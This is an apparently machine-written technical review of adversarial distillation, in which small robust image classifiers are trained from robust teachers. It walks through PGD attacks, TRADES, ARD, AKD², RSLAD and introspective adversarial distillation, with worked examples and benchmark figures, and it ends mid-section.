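# Unreliable robust teachers and adaptive trust in adversarial distillation

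## Adversarial training and distillation from a robust teacher

Adversarial distillation trains a small image classifier, called the student (S), to resist deliberate tampering with its input. The student learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger classifier, called the teacher (T), that already resists such tampering. Researchers use this method because the most robust networks are very large, and phones and cameras have little room for them. It combines two older techniques, adversarial training and knowledge distillation. Much of the work on it since 2021 concerns the teacher's errors on some of the student's training inputs.

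### Adversarial examples

An image classifier turns an image x, which is a list of pixel values, into a vector of probabilities, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest probability. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has changed slightly so that the classifier misclassifies it, although a person sees the same picture. The perturbation budget ε limits the change. In most of this work ε is 8/255, so each colour value of each pixel can change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

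Most experiments use three datasets of small photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 pixels square, in 10 classes. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and images 64 pixels square. The students are usually ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, and MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones and has a few million. The teachers are mostly WideResNets, which are named by depth and width. WideResNet-34-10, for example, has 34 layers, is ten times as wide as the basic design, and has about 46 million weights.

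Without special training, even a good classifier has no resistance to adversarial attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 0.0% once an attacker may alter them within the budget.

Attackers find such images with the same tool that trains the network, the gradient. Training asks how the loss changes with the weights and moves the weights to lower it. An attack asks how the loss changes with the pixels and moves the pixels to raise it. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats this update:

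x̃ ← Π[ x̃ + η · sign(∇ CE(y, S(x̃))) ]

Here y is the correct class, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that S gives to y, so it grows as that probability falls. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient ∇ with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction to move each pixel. The step size is η, and the projection Π clips any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. With η = 2/255, a pixel that starts at x and moves the same way each time reaches the edge after four steps, then stays there unless its direction changes. PGD-10 and PGD-20 are the attack with 10 and 20 steps. Since the attack uses the student's gradients, its result x̃ is a student-crafted adversarial example.

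### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training, which Aleksander Madry's group at MIT put into its standard form in 2017, runs the attack during training and fits the network to what the attack finds. It is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over the weights of S, of the average over (x, y), of [ max over x̃ within ε of x, of CE(y, S(x̃)) ]

The maximisation is the inner search, which PGD solves approximately, and the loss that the network then minimises on x̃ is the outer loss. Both use cross-entropy here, but they can use different losses, and adversarial distillation methods differ largely in which loss they use for each.

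Robustness of this kind reduces ordinary accuracy somewhat. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) show how this can happen with a toy example in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. The example divides a line into segments of length ε, with the two classes alternating from one segment to the next. A classifier that follows the segments exactly makes no errors on clean points, but every point is within reach of a segment of the other class, so an attacker can always cause an error. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but attacks cannot make it any worse. The conflict between robustness and accuracy is much milder for real photographs.

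Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts: the natural error on clean inputs, and the boundary error, which is the share of points that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. In the many-class form that Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, give, the loss is

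CE(y, S(x)) + λ · max KL(S(x) ‖ S(x̃))

where the maximum runs over all x̃ within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability vector lies from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero when the two vectors match and positive otherwise. The target p comes first and the student's prediction q second, an order that several papers reverse. In the form above, a larger λ buys more robustness at the expense of clean accuracy. (In the 2019 paper λ sits in a denominator and works the other way round.)

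A small example makes the sizes concrete. Suppose that there are three classes, cat, dog and frog, that the picture shows a cat, and that the two networks give these probabilities:

| | Cat (correct) | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| T(x), teacher on the clean image | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| T(x̃), teacher on the attacked image | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| S(x), student on the clean image | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
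| S(x̃), student on the attacked image | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Both networks recognise the cat in the clean image. The attack, which used only the student's gradients, turns both answers to "dog". For the student,

KL(S(x) ‖ S(x̃)) = 0.60 ln(0.60/0.20) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.70) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.10) = 0.659 − 0.254 + 0 ≈ 0.405

The value is about 0.37 in the opposite order, so the order makes a small difference here. With λ = 6, the second term of the TRADES loss is 2.43 and the first is 0.51, so the loss mainly pushes the student to make its two predictions agree.

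That second term compares the network's prediction under attack with its own prediction on the clean image, whatever that prediction is, and uses no label. It can therefore be used when no trustworthy target is available, which is why student introspection, a later remedy for teachers that make mistakes, adopts it.

### Soft labels, temperature and entropy

Ordinary training uses a hard label as its target, with probability 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest, so (1, 0, 0) for the cat. Knowledge distillation instead uses a soft label, the whole probability vector of a trained teacher, such as T(x) = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10). The smaller entries add information missing from the hard label, in this case that the cat looks more like a dog than a frog.

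Entropy measures how spread out such a vector is:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

A hard label has entropy 0. With three classes, entropy is highest when all three probabilities are equal, at ln 3, or about 1.10 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The teacher's entropy is about 0.80 on the clean cat and 0.361 + 0.306 + 0.230, or about 0.90, on the attacked one. A teacher with low entropy is confident but may be wrong. S(x) has the same three probabilities as T(x̃) in a different order, so its entropy is also about 0.90, but S(x) gives the right answer and T(x̃) the wrong one.

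Cross-entropy and KL divergence differ only by the entropy of the target, because CE(p, q) = KL(p ‖ q) + H(p). When the target is fixed, the student cannot change H(p), so minimising the KL divergence is equivalent to minimising the cross-entropy. With a hard label, H(p) = 0 and the two losses are equal.

The temperature τ controls how soft the labels are. A network computes a raw score zₖ for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities by dividing each exp(zₖ/τ) by the sum of these terms over all classes. Setting τ = 1 gives the ordinary output. Raising τ to 2 flattens the teacher's probabilities from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to about (0.52, 0.28, 0.20) and increases their entropy from 0.80 to 1.02. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so a higher temperature cannot correct a wrong prediction.

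Soft labels alone do not make a network robust. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of defensive distillation, a 2016 defence that took its soft labels from an ordinary teacher and was soon broken by a stronger attack. Adversarial distillation starts from a teacher that is itself adversarially trained, and trains the student on attacked images. The target is the teacher's output on the clean image, T(x), its output on the attacked image, T(x̃), or a mixture that includes them. The attacked images add a complication that ordinary distillation lacks, because they change whenever the student changes and the teacher saw none of them in its own training. The clean images, and the teacher's outputs on them, stay the same throughout training.

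### How researchers measure robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Papers on robust networks always report it, but seldom next to the figure for an ordinary network, so the loss in accuracy is easy to overlook. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the 186 networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy is 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100.

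Robust accuracy is harder to measure because it depends on the attack. PGD accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a PGD attack. It is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where PGD failed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes how evidence that PGD-type attacks overestimate robustness led to AutoAttack, now the standard test. The appendix to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack's four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on differences between the raw scores. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, queries the network without using gradients. An image counts as robust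 only if it survives all four. Their settings are fixed, so researchers cannot weaken the attacks to favour a particular defence.

The difference between robust accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack can be large. TRADES reported 56.6% on CIFAR-10 under PGD, and RobustBench lists it at 53.08% under AutoAttack. Four published defences near the bottom of the same leaderboard keep less than 2%. A common cause is gradient masking, in which training makes the loss flat or jagged around the images, so PGD misses adversarial examples that an attack with a different search method can find.

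This matters for distillation because the gains are small. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 of 52.46% for a ResNet-18 student and 50.86% for a MobileNetV2 student. These are 0.44 and 0.58 points above the best competing methods, but the students give up 1.32 and 0.92 points of clean accuracy. If PGD overestimates the robust accuracy of one method by three points and another by two, it can easily put them in the wrong order. A method that improves PGD accuracy without changing AutoAttack accuracy has probably done little more than make the student harder for PGD to attack.

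AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples. For this reason, *RobustBench*, the 2021 paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites attacks tailored to particular defences, and the site shows a "best known" robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. For one defence with an unusual activation function, the best known accuracy is 7.40%, compared with 18.50% under AutoAttack. The distilled students are conventional networks, though, and for those AutoAttack is about as good a measure as the field has.

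### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that prolonged training reduces the test accuracy of adversarially trained networks, though it usually does not harm ordinary ones. When they repeated the standard CIFAR-10 experiment, test accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. On CIFAR-100, robust test accuracy fell from a peak of 28.1% to 21.4%. This decline is called robust overfitting. It also occurs with TRADES, which fell from 55.9% at its best to 49.4% at the end in their reproduction.

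The obvious remedy is to save a checkpoint of the network at every epoch and keep the best one. Rice and colleagues found that this alone brought plain adversarial training up to the level of TRADES, and they concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the published improvements on plain adversarial training. They also tried weight penalties, several kinds of data augmentation and gentler learning-rate schedules, but none of these alone did significantly better than early stopping. Extra unlabelled data was a partial exception.

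The same method on the same data can differ by six to eight points depending on which checkpoint its inventors report. A new method that only slows overfitting will look like a large improvement at the last checkpoint and no improvement at the best one. This is a real risk for distillation, since soft labels can themselves slow overfitting, and some researchers have used them for that purpose. A comparison is fair only if both methods follow the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, and it is more informative if it reports both the best and last figures. Lee and Chung use the gap between a student's best and last PGD-20 accuracy as their measure of robust overfitting.

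There is a subtler problem with "best". Rice and colleagues' best figures are the highest that the network reached on the test images themselves, which lets the test set choose the winner and biases the result upwards. A cleaner protocol holds back some training images, picks the checkpoint by PGD-10 accuracy on those, and runs AutoAttack on the test set afterwards. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) follows it. (The catastrophic overfitting of the title is a separate failure, which afflicts cheap one-step attacks.)

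### The best robust accuracy on record

In April 2026, the highest best-known robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench was 73.71%, from a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the real ones. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. A variant called MeanSparse scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a tailored attack lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and so puts MeanSparse first. For CIFAR-100, the highest best-known robust accuracy is 42.66%.

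Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, and in October *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, still gave 74% as the state of the art. More computation alone is unlikely to raise this record much. Training the record network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and a scaling law fitted by the team that trained it predicts that reaching the plateau, at about 90%, would take about 10³⁰. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63%, but this result is not directly comparable because the network randomises its computation and was tested with a version of AutoAttack made for such networks. The leading recipe is still adversarial training with the TRADES loss and images from a diffusion model, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026).

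The strongest available teacher, at 73.71%, is roughly 15 to 23 points ahead of small networks, and the gap is widest for those trained without extra images. The best ResNet-18 on the leaderboard reaches 55.54% with 10 million synthetic images, and the best without extra images reaches 52.48%. The similar PreActResNet-18 reaches 58.50% with 100 million. Under a plain 100-epoch protocol with no added data, a strong fast method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* gives ResNet-18 about 50.5%.

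## Early methods that trusted the teacher fully, and the discovery of its errors (2019 to 2021)

The early methods ARD (2019), AKD² (2021) and RSLAD (2021) set the pattern for adversarial distillation. All three use the teacher's probabilities as a target even where the teacher is wrong, which is what later researchers mean by trusting it fully. They differ in the loss for the inner search and in the image the teacher receives. ARD and RSLAD give the teacher the clean image x and train the student towards T(x), while AKD² gives it the attacked image x̃ and trains the student towards T(x̃). The choice of image matters more than the choice of loss for the errors that researchers found in 2021, because those errors occur on attacked images.

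### ARD

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, began with plain distillation, in which the student trains only on clean images. Students taught by an ordinary ResNet-18 had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 attack. A MobileNetV2 student taught by an adversarially trained ResNet-18 reached 38.21%, compared with 44.46% for its teacher.

Larger robust teachers produced much less robust students. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES scored 56.61%, but its MobileNetV2 student scored only 21.69%. An adversarially trained WideResNet scored 45.75% and its student 5.46%, although the student's clean accuracy was 92.49%, eight points above the teacher's. The student probably beat its teacher on clean accuracy because the teacher's outputs on the training images were close to the correct hard labels. If so, the student received little more than ordinary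 training, which gives no robustness.

ARD adds an attack on the student:

- Inner search: find the x̃ that maximises CE(y, S(x̃))
- Outer loss: α τ² KL(T(x) ‖ S(x̃)) + (1 − α) CE(y, S(x))

The search is the same as in ordinary adversarial training. The first term of the outer loss pulls the student's output on the attacked image towards the teacher's output on the clean image. Both networks use the temperature τ, which Goldblum and colleagues set to 30 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on CIFAR-100. Dividing the scores by τ shrinks the gradient, and the factor τ² restores its scale.

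The second term rewards correct answers on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues usually set α = 1, which removes it, because even a little of it is expensive. With α = 0.95, the clean accuracy of a MobileNetV2 student rose from 82.63% to 84.70%, but its PGD-20 accuracy fell from 50.42% to 46.28%. Their main CIFAR-10 results for this student, with α = 1 wherever there is a teacher, were:

| Training of the MobileNetV2 student | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
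|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 83.59% | 44.79% |
| Plain distillation from ResNet-18 (44.46%) | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| Plain distillation from WideResNet-34-10 (56.61%) | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| ARD from ResNet-18 (44.46%) | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| ARD from WideResNet-34-10 (56.61%) | 82.63% | 50.42% |

ARD beat adversarial training by about 3.5 points with a student that has 5% of the WideResNet's weights. On CIFAR-100, with α = 0.93, the MobileNetV2 student reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to its teacher's 28.36% and well above the 22.80% it reached without a teacher.

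The last two rows of the table are an early sign that a much more robust teacher may not produce a much more robust student. The WideResNet teacher was 12 points more robust than the ResNet-18 teacher, but its student was only 0.2 points more robust than the ResNet-18's student. The WideResNet's student did have higher clean accuracy, by about three points.

ARD students are sometimes more robust than their teachers. A ResNet-18 distilled from a ResNet-18 reached 51.21% robust accuracy, against the teacher's 44.46%. Part of this gain probably comes from a weak baseline, since the ResNet-18 teacher was less robust than the much smaller MobileNetV2. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, the 2021 paper that introduced RSLAD, reports 49.11% or 51.11% for a plain adversarially trained ResNet-18 at its best checkpoint, depending on the PGD attack settings.

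Goldblum and colleagues also tried the two main alternatives to their design, and describe both in an appendix without figures. Using T(x̃) instead of T(x) as the target lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Replacing the cross-entropy in the inner search with a KL divergence lowered clean accuracy and did not improve robust accuracy. AKD² later used T(x̃) as the target, and RSLAD used the KL divergence in the inner search.

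Using T(x) as the target also saves computation, because the teacher can process the clean images just once, before training starts. Using T(x̃) requires running the teacher on every new attacked image, which is slow when the teacher is twenty times the size of the student.

### AKD²

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, had a different aim. They wanted to stop robust overfitting, the late fall in robust test accuracy, and used distillation to soften the training targets. Their method has two teachers, one adversarially trained and one ordinary. Zhu and colleagues later named it AKD² and wrote its loss in the form below, where T is the robust teacher and N the ordinary one:

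- Inner search: find the x̃ that maximises CE(y, S(x̃))
- Outer loss: λ₁ CE(y, S(x̃)) + λ₂ τ² KL(T(x̃) ‖ S(x̃)) + λ₃ τ² KL(N(x̃) ‖ S(x̃))

The recommended weights are λ₁ = 0.25, λ₂ = 0.5 and λ₃ = 0.25, so the robust teacher supplies half of the target. Both teachers receive the attacked image. The loss on that image also includes the correct label, whereas ARD with α = 1 uses no label.

Chen and colleagues combined this loss with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over the later part of training. Together, the two changes raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points, across five datasets and several kinds of adversarial training. These gains are for the combination, so they do not measure the effect of distillation alone.

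In 2021, Zhu and colleagues compared the AKD² loss with others on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 as both teacher and student. With an adversarially trained teacher, the AKD² student reached 48.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 46.70% for the teacher and 48.05% for a student trained with ARD. With a TRADES teacher, the AKD² student reached 48.52%, about one percentage point below the teacher's 49.47%.

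Zhu and colleagues tested the two teachers separately in an ablation. A student trained with the label and the ordinary teacher had 84.30% clean accuracy and 50.67% PGD-20 accuracy. With the label and the robust teacher, it had 82.66% and 51.72%. With both teachers, it had 83.52% and 51.36%. The ordinary teacher therefore raises clean accuracy but somewhat reduces robustness, and AKD² compromises between the two by using both teachers.

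### RSLAD

Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, started from the observation that TRADES is already a kind of distillation, in which the network acts as its own teacher. Plain adversarial training uses hard labels, TRADES uses soft labels from the network itself, and ARD uses soft labels from a stronger network. Robustness had mostly risen along that sequence, so Zi and colleagues replaced every remaining hard label with the teacher's clean output. They called the method Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD):

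- Inner search: find the x̃ that maximises KL(T(x) ‖ S(x̃))
- Outer loss: (1 − α) KL(T(x) ‖ S(x)) + α KL(T(x) ‖ S(x̃))

The temperature is 1 throughout. (The paper's main equation has x where the inner search needs x̃, but its table of losses has the correct form.)

RSLAD's inner search can choose a different image than the old search would. Suppose that the teacher's answer on the clean cat is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) for cat, dog and frog, and that the attack can reach two images. The student answers (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) on the first and (0.22, 0.08, 0.70) on the second. The old search maximises cross-entropy, which depends only on the student's probability for "cat", so it chooses the first image, with a loss of 1.61 against 1.51. RSLAD's search maximises the KL divergence from the teacher's answer, which is larger for the second image, at 0.80 against 0.63, because the teacher gave "frog" less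 probability than "dog". RSLAD's search thus favours mistakes that are unlikely according to the teacher.

Zi and colleagues reported these AutoAttack accuracies at the best checkpoint, which they chose by PGD accuracy for every method:

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45.83% | 46.32% | 21.79% | 24.71% |
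| TRADES | 49.23% | 47.17% | 23.94% | 24.16% |
| ARD | 49.19% | 48.34% | 25.65% | 25.53% |
| RSLAD | 51.49% | 50.17% | 26.70% | 26.12% |

The CIFAR-10 teacher, the same kind of TRADES WideResNet-34-10 that Goldblum and colleagues had used, scored 53.08%. The CIFAR-100 teacher, a WideResNet-70-16, scored 30.03%. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 student came within 1.6 points of a teacher about four times its size. Robust overfitting also nearly disappeared. The student still scored 51.32% at the last checkpoint, while plain adversarial training fell from 45.83% to 43.64%.

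The table also gives a stricter test of ARD than was possible when the method was introduced, since AutoAttack appeared only in 2020. On CIFAR-10, ARD was no better than TRADES, which needs no teacher, with ResNet-18, but it was 1.2 points better with MobileNetV2. On CIFAR-100 it was between 1.4 and 1.7 points better.

RSLAD's 2.30-point advantage over ARD on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 also needs correcting, because Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs and ARD for its original 200. When they trained ARD for 300 epochs, it reached 49.70%, which leaves 1.79 points for the losses. Changing only the inner search raised ARD to 50.35%, a gain of 0.65 points, and changing only the outer loss raised it to 49.94%, a gain of 0.24. Together, the two changes gained about twice the sum of their separate gains. The improvement from the KL inner search conflicts with what Goldblum and colleagues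 found in 2019, perhaps because the students and temperatures differed.

Zi and colleagues also tested whether the source of the soft labels matters by training the same student with three kinds of target in the RSLAD losses. Labels from the robust teacher gave 51.49% accuracy under AutoAttack. Label smoothing, which moves a fixed share of the probability from the correct class to the others, gave 47.88%. Labels from an ordinary teacher gave 42.87%, less than adversarial training with hard labels.

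### Robust saturation

In the RSLAD experiments, a more robust teacher did not always produce a more robust student. Zi and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from six teachers of increasing size. The three smallest were ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers. The other three were WideResNets, starting with the 34-10 and going up to the 34-20 and then the 70-16. The student's AutoAttack accuracy rose through WideResNet-34-10, then fell with the two largest teachers, although those were more robust. Zi and colleagues called this robust saturation and suggested that the largest teachers are too complex for a small student to copy.

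When teachers were small, the student outperformed them, most clearly when both networks were ResNet-18s. Zi and colleagues concluded that one round of adversarial training does not bring a network to its full capacity, and that a second round, with the first network as teacher, closes some of the gap.

The evidence for the decline with the largest teachers is limited because it comes from only two of them. Zi and colleagues trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES but took the two largest from another group. Size and training recipe therefore changed together at the point where the student's accuracy began to fall, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Size alone also cannot explain Goldblum and colleagues' plain-distillation results, in which two WideResNet-34-10 teachers trained with different recipes produced students that scored 5.46% and 21.69%. The decline is not unique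 to Zi and colleagues' six teachers, though, as *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that more robust teachers often fail to help their students and sometimes harm them.

### What changes when the teacher receives the attacked image

The cat example shows how much depends on the image that the teacher receives. There the attack turned both networks' answers to "dog", with S(x̃) = (0.20, 0.70, 0.10) and T(x̃) = (0.30, 0.60, 0.10). The two possible losses are:

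KL(T(x) ‖ S(x̃)) = 0.70 ln(0.70/0.20) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.70) + 0 = 0.877 − 0.251 ≈ 0.63

KL(T(x̃) ‖ S(x̃)) = 0.30 ln(0.30/0.20) + 0.60 ln(0.60/0.70) + 0 = 0.122 − 0.092 ≈ 0.03

The first loss is about twenty times the second, but the gradient better indicates how the student will change. At temperature 1, a training step moves the student's raw scores in proportion to the target minus the student's current probabilities. With T(x) as the target, that difference is (+0.50, −0.50, 0), a strong push from "dog" to "cat". With T(x̃), it is (+0.10, −0.10, 0). The direction is still right, because the teacher is slightly less wrong than the student, but the push is a fifth as strong. It stops when the student reaches (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), where the loss is zero and the student still answers "dog".

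AKD² combines this second loss with other terms, and its hard label can correct the robust teacher's error. With τ = 1, the three terms of its outer loss are equivalent to a single cross-entropy with a weighted average of the three targets. The label contributes 0.25 × (1, 0, 0) and the robust teacher contributes 0.5 × (0.30, 0.60, 0.10), for a sum of (0.40, 0.30, 0.05). The ordinary teacher has the remaining weight of 0.25. If it is certain of "cat", the average becomes (0.65, 0.30, 0.05) and the student learns the right class. If the attack also fools the ordinary teacher and makes it certain of "dog", the average is (0.40, 0.55, 0.05) and the student learns the wrong class.

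ARD and RSLAD avoid this problem when the teacher classifies the clean image correctly. They also train the student to do more than the teacher can, since the target can be "cat" for an input that the teacher classifies as "dog". This is how a student can become more robust than its teacher.

### The measurement of 2021

In June 2021 Zhu and colleagues reported how often teachers make such errors. During distillation on CIFAR-10, they tracked the teacher's accuracy on clean images and on the adversarial examples that the student's attack produced at that stage of training. Accuracy on the clean images necessarily stayed constant, but accuracy on the adversarial examples fell steadily. They published the decline only as a curve, without giving a number in the text or on the code page.

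Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to the teacher's training. A teacher learns to resist attacks built from its own gradients, but the attacks in distillation are built from the student's gradients and become harder as the student becomes more robust. The teacher therefore has to classify images that it never saw in training, and Zhu and colleagues argue that it cannot be expected to be right on all of them.

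This reason is correct, but it probably explains only a small part of the errors. Every student-crafted example lies within the perturbation budget, and a teacher that is truly robust on an image classifies every point within that budget correctly, whichever network the attack used. The teacher's accuracy on the student's attacks therefore cannot fall below its true robust accuracy on the same images, and it errs only on images where it was already vulnerable. In most of these cases, the teacher's own attack would have found the weakness too. For the TRADES WideResNet-34-10, PGD-20 accuracy is only about 3.5 points above AutoAttack accuracy, so a stronger search breaks few test images that the teacher's own PGD attack does not.

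The steady fall during training must have another cause, most likely that the student's attacks become more effective against the teacher. Early in training the student is a poor classifier, and attacks built from its gradients do little damage to other networks. As the student learns to respond to images more like the teacher does, more of its attacks work on both. If so, the teacher's errors are partly a sign that distillation is working.

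### Three cases, and a fourth

Zhu and colleagues sorted the training images by the teacher's two answers and proposed a treatment for each group:

| Teacher on the clean image | Teacher on the attacked image | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Trust the teacher |
| Right | Wrong | Trust the teacher partly, and the student's own clean prediction partly |
| Wrong | Wrong | Trust only the student's own clean prediction |

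During training on CIFAR-10, the number of images that the teacher classified correctly in both clean and adversarial form fell, while the number it classified correctly only in clean form rose. The cat in the example belongs to the second group.

Zhu and colleagues treat that group with caution because the teacher is not always correct on perturbed versions of the image, so its knowledge of the image may not be robust. By the end of training, the student is fairly robust itself and may be as good a guide. When the teacher gets both the clean and attacked versions of an image wrong, its soft label amounts to a wrong label. Pulling the student's prediction on the attacked image towards its prediction on the clean one, as TRADES does, at least makes the two agree, even where the clean prediction is also wrong. Zhu and colleagues' weighting scheme, introspective adversarial distillation, applies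 these rules.

The table omits the case where the teacher is wrong on the clean image but right on the attacked one. The version of the paper published at ICLR in 2022 says this case does not exist, and its plot counts only the other three. The intuition is that an attack makes classification harder, so it should not correct a mistake.

That intuition holds only for the network under attack, and only roughly. The attack here lowers the student's probability for the correct class and does not constrain the teacher. Suppose the teacher misclassifies a clean image of a cat as a dog, with probabilities (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) for cat, dog and frog, while the student classifies it correctly. If "frog" is the easiest mistake to force on the student, the attack makes the image look less like a cat and more like a frog, and may also remove the features that led the teacher to predict "dog". The teacher's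 probabilities could become (0.45, 0.25, 0.30), which changes its prediction to "cat". With three or more classes, even an attack on the teacher itself could correct its prediction. For example, its probabilities might go from (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) to (0.36, 0.32, 0.32), which raises the cross-entropy from 0.92 to 1.02 but moves "cat" into first place.

The fourth case is therefore possible but probably rare. It requires an image near one of the teacher's decision boundaries and an attack that moves the image away from the teacher's mistake. Such an attack is less likely because networks trained on the same images tend to make similar mistakes. The case should be more common on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where the teacher misclassifies far more clean images and the student's attack can move an image toward many more wrong classes.

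Zhu and colleagues' remedy weights T(x) according to the teacher's probability for the correct class on x̃. In the fourth case that probability is high but T(x) is wrong, so the remedy gives a large weight to a wrong target.

### Which early methods the errors affect

Of the three methods, only AKD² uses the teacher's answers on attacked images, T(x̃), whose accuracy Zhu and colleagues saw decline. These answers make up half of its target, so as the teacher makes more errors on them, more of the target is wrong.

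However, the damage appears to be small. Zhu and colleagues tested a variant of AKD² that gives less weight to the robust teacher when its prediction disagrees with the correct label. On CIFAR-10, PGD-20 accuracy rose from 51.36% to 51.49%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.52% to 83.37%. The robustness gain is too small to support a strong conclusion, and the hard label in AKD² may already have corrected most of the teacher's errors.

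ARD and RSLAD never compute T(x̃). Zhu and colleagues use ARD as their example of a method that trusts an unreliable teacher, but ARD's target for a given image is T(x), which stays the same throughout training, so the decline they measured does not affect it. The decline matters to ARD only through their further argument that a teacher which fails near an image is a poor guide to the image itself. The cat example does not support that argument, because there T(x) gives the right class and a stronger push towards it than the student's own clean prediction would.

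When the teacher's prediction on a clean image, T(x), is wrong, RSLAD and ARD with α = 1 train the student to give the wrong answer for every perturbation of the image within the budget, with no hard label to correct it. The teacher's errors on clean images are present from the first epoch and do not increase. They should be most frequent on harder datasets. The CIFAR-100 teacher that Zi and colleagues used classified only 60.86% of clean test images correctly, though its accuracy on the training images was presumably higher.

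The June 2021 results of Zhu and colleagues on Tiny-ImageNet look like an extreme example of a student harmed by trusting its teacher. Their adversarially trained teacher had 46.16% clean accuracy and 18.04% under AutoAttack. The ARD student, with the same architecture, had 25.56% and 4.17%, while the AKD² student, which kept the hard label, had 47.48% and 18.10%. Zhu and colleagues blame the large amount of unreliable guidance in ARD. But a student that simply reproduced its teacher would have scored about 46% on clean images, so the teacher's wrong labels cannot explain all of the loss. Part of it probably comes from a training setup that did not suit ARD. RSLAD also has no hard labels, yet it was the most robust of the methods that Zi and colleagues compared on CIFAR-100.

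## Introspective adversarial distillation and partial trust (2021 to 2022)

Zhu and colleagues proposed introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) to address the teacher's errors on attacked images. The student still copies the teacher, but it also learns to give the attacked image the same answer that it gives the clean one. This second objective gets more weight when the teacher does badly on the attacked image.

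The June 2021 version of introspective adversarial distillation (IAD) has a single loss, which moves weight from the teacher to the student. The version that appeared at ICLR in 2022 has two losses, IAD-I and IAD-II, and IAD-I never lowers the teacher's weight. This difference matters when deciding what produced the gains.

### The trust weight

For each training image, the student's PGD attack produces x̃, and the teacher then classifies it. IAD converts the teacher's answer into a trust weight:

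α = (probability that T gives the correct class on x̃)^β

The exponent β is a constant that the experimenter chooses. (This α varies from image to image, unlike the fixed α in the formulas for ARD and RSLAD.) The 2021 loss is

α KL(T(x) ‖ S(x̃)) + (1 − α) KL(S(x) ‖ S(x̃))

The first term comes from ARD. The second is the consistency term from TRADES, which Zhu and colleagues call student introspection. When α is 1, the loss is the same as ARD's, and as α falls, the student relies more on its own predictions.

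Everything depends on β, because it sets how far a bad answer from the teacher lowers α:

| Teacher's probability for the correct class on x̃ | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

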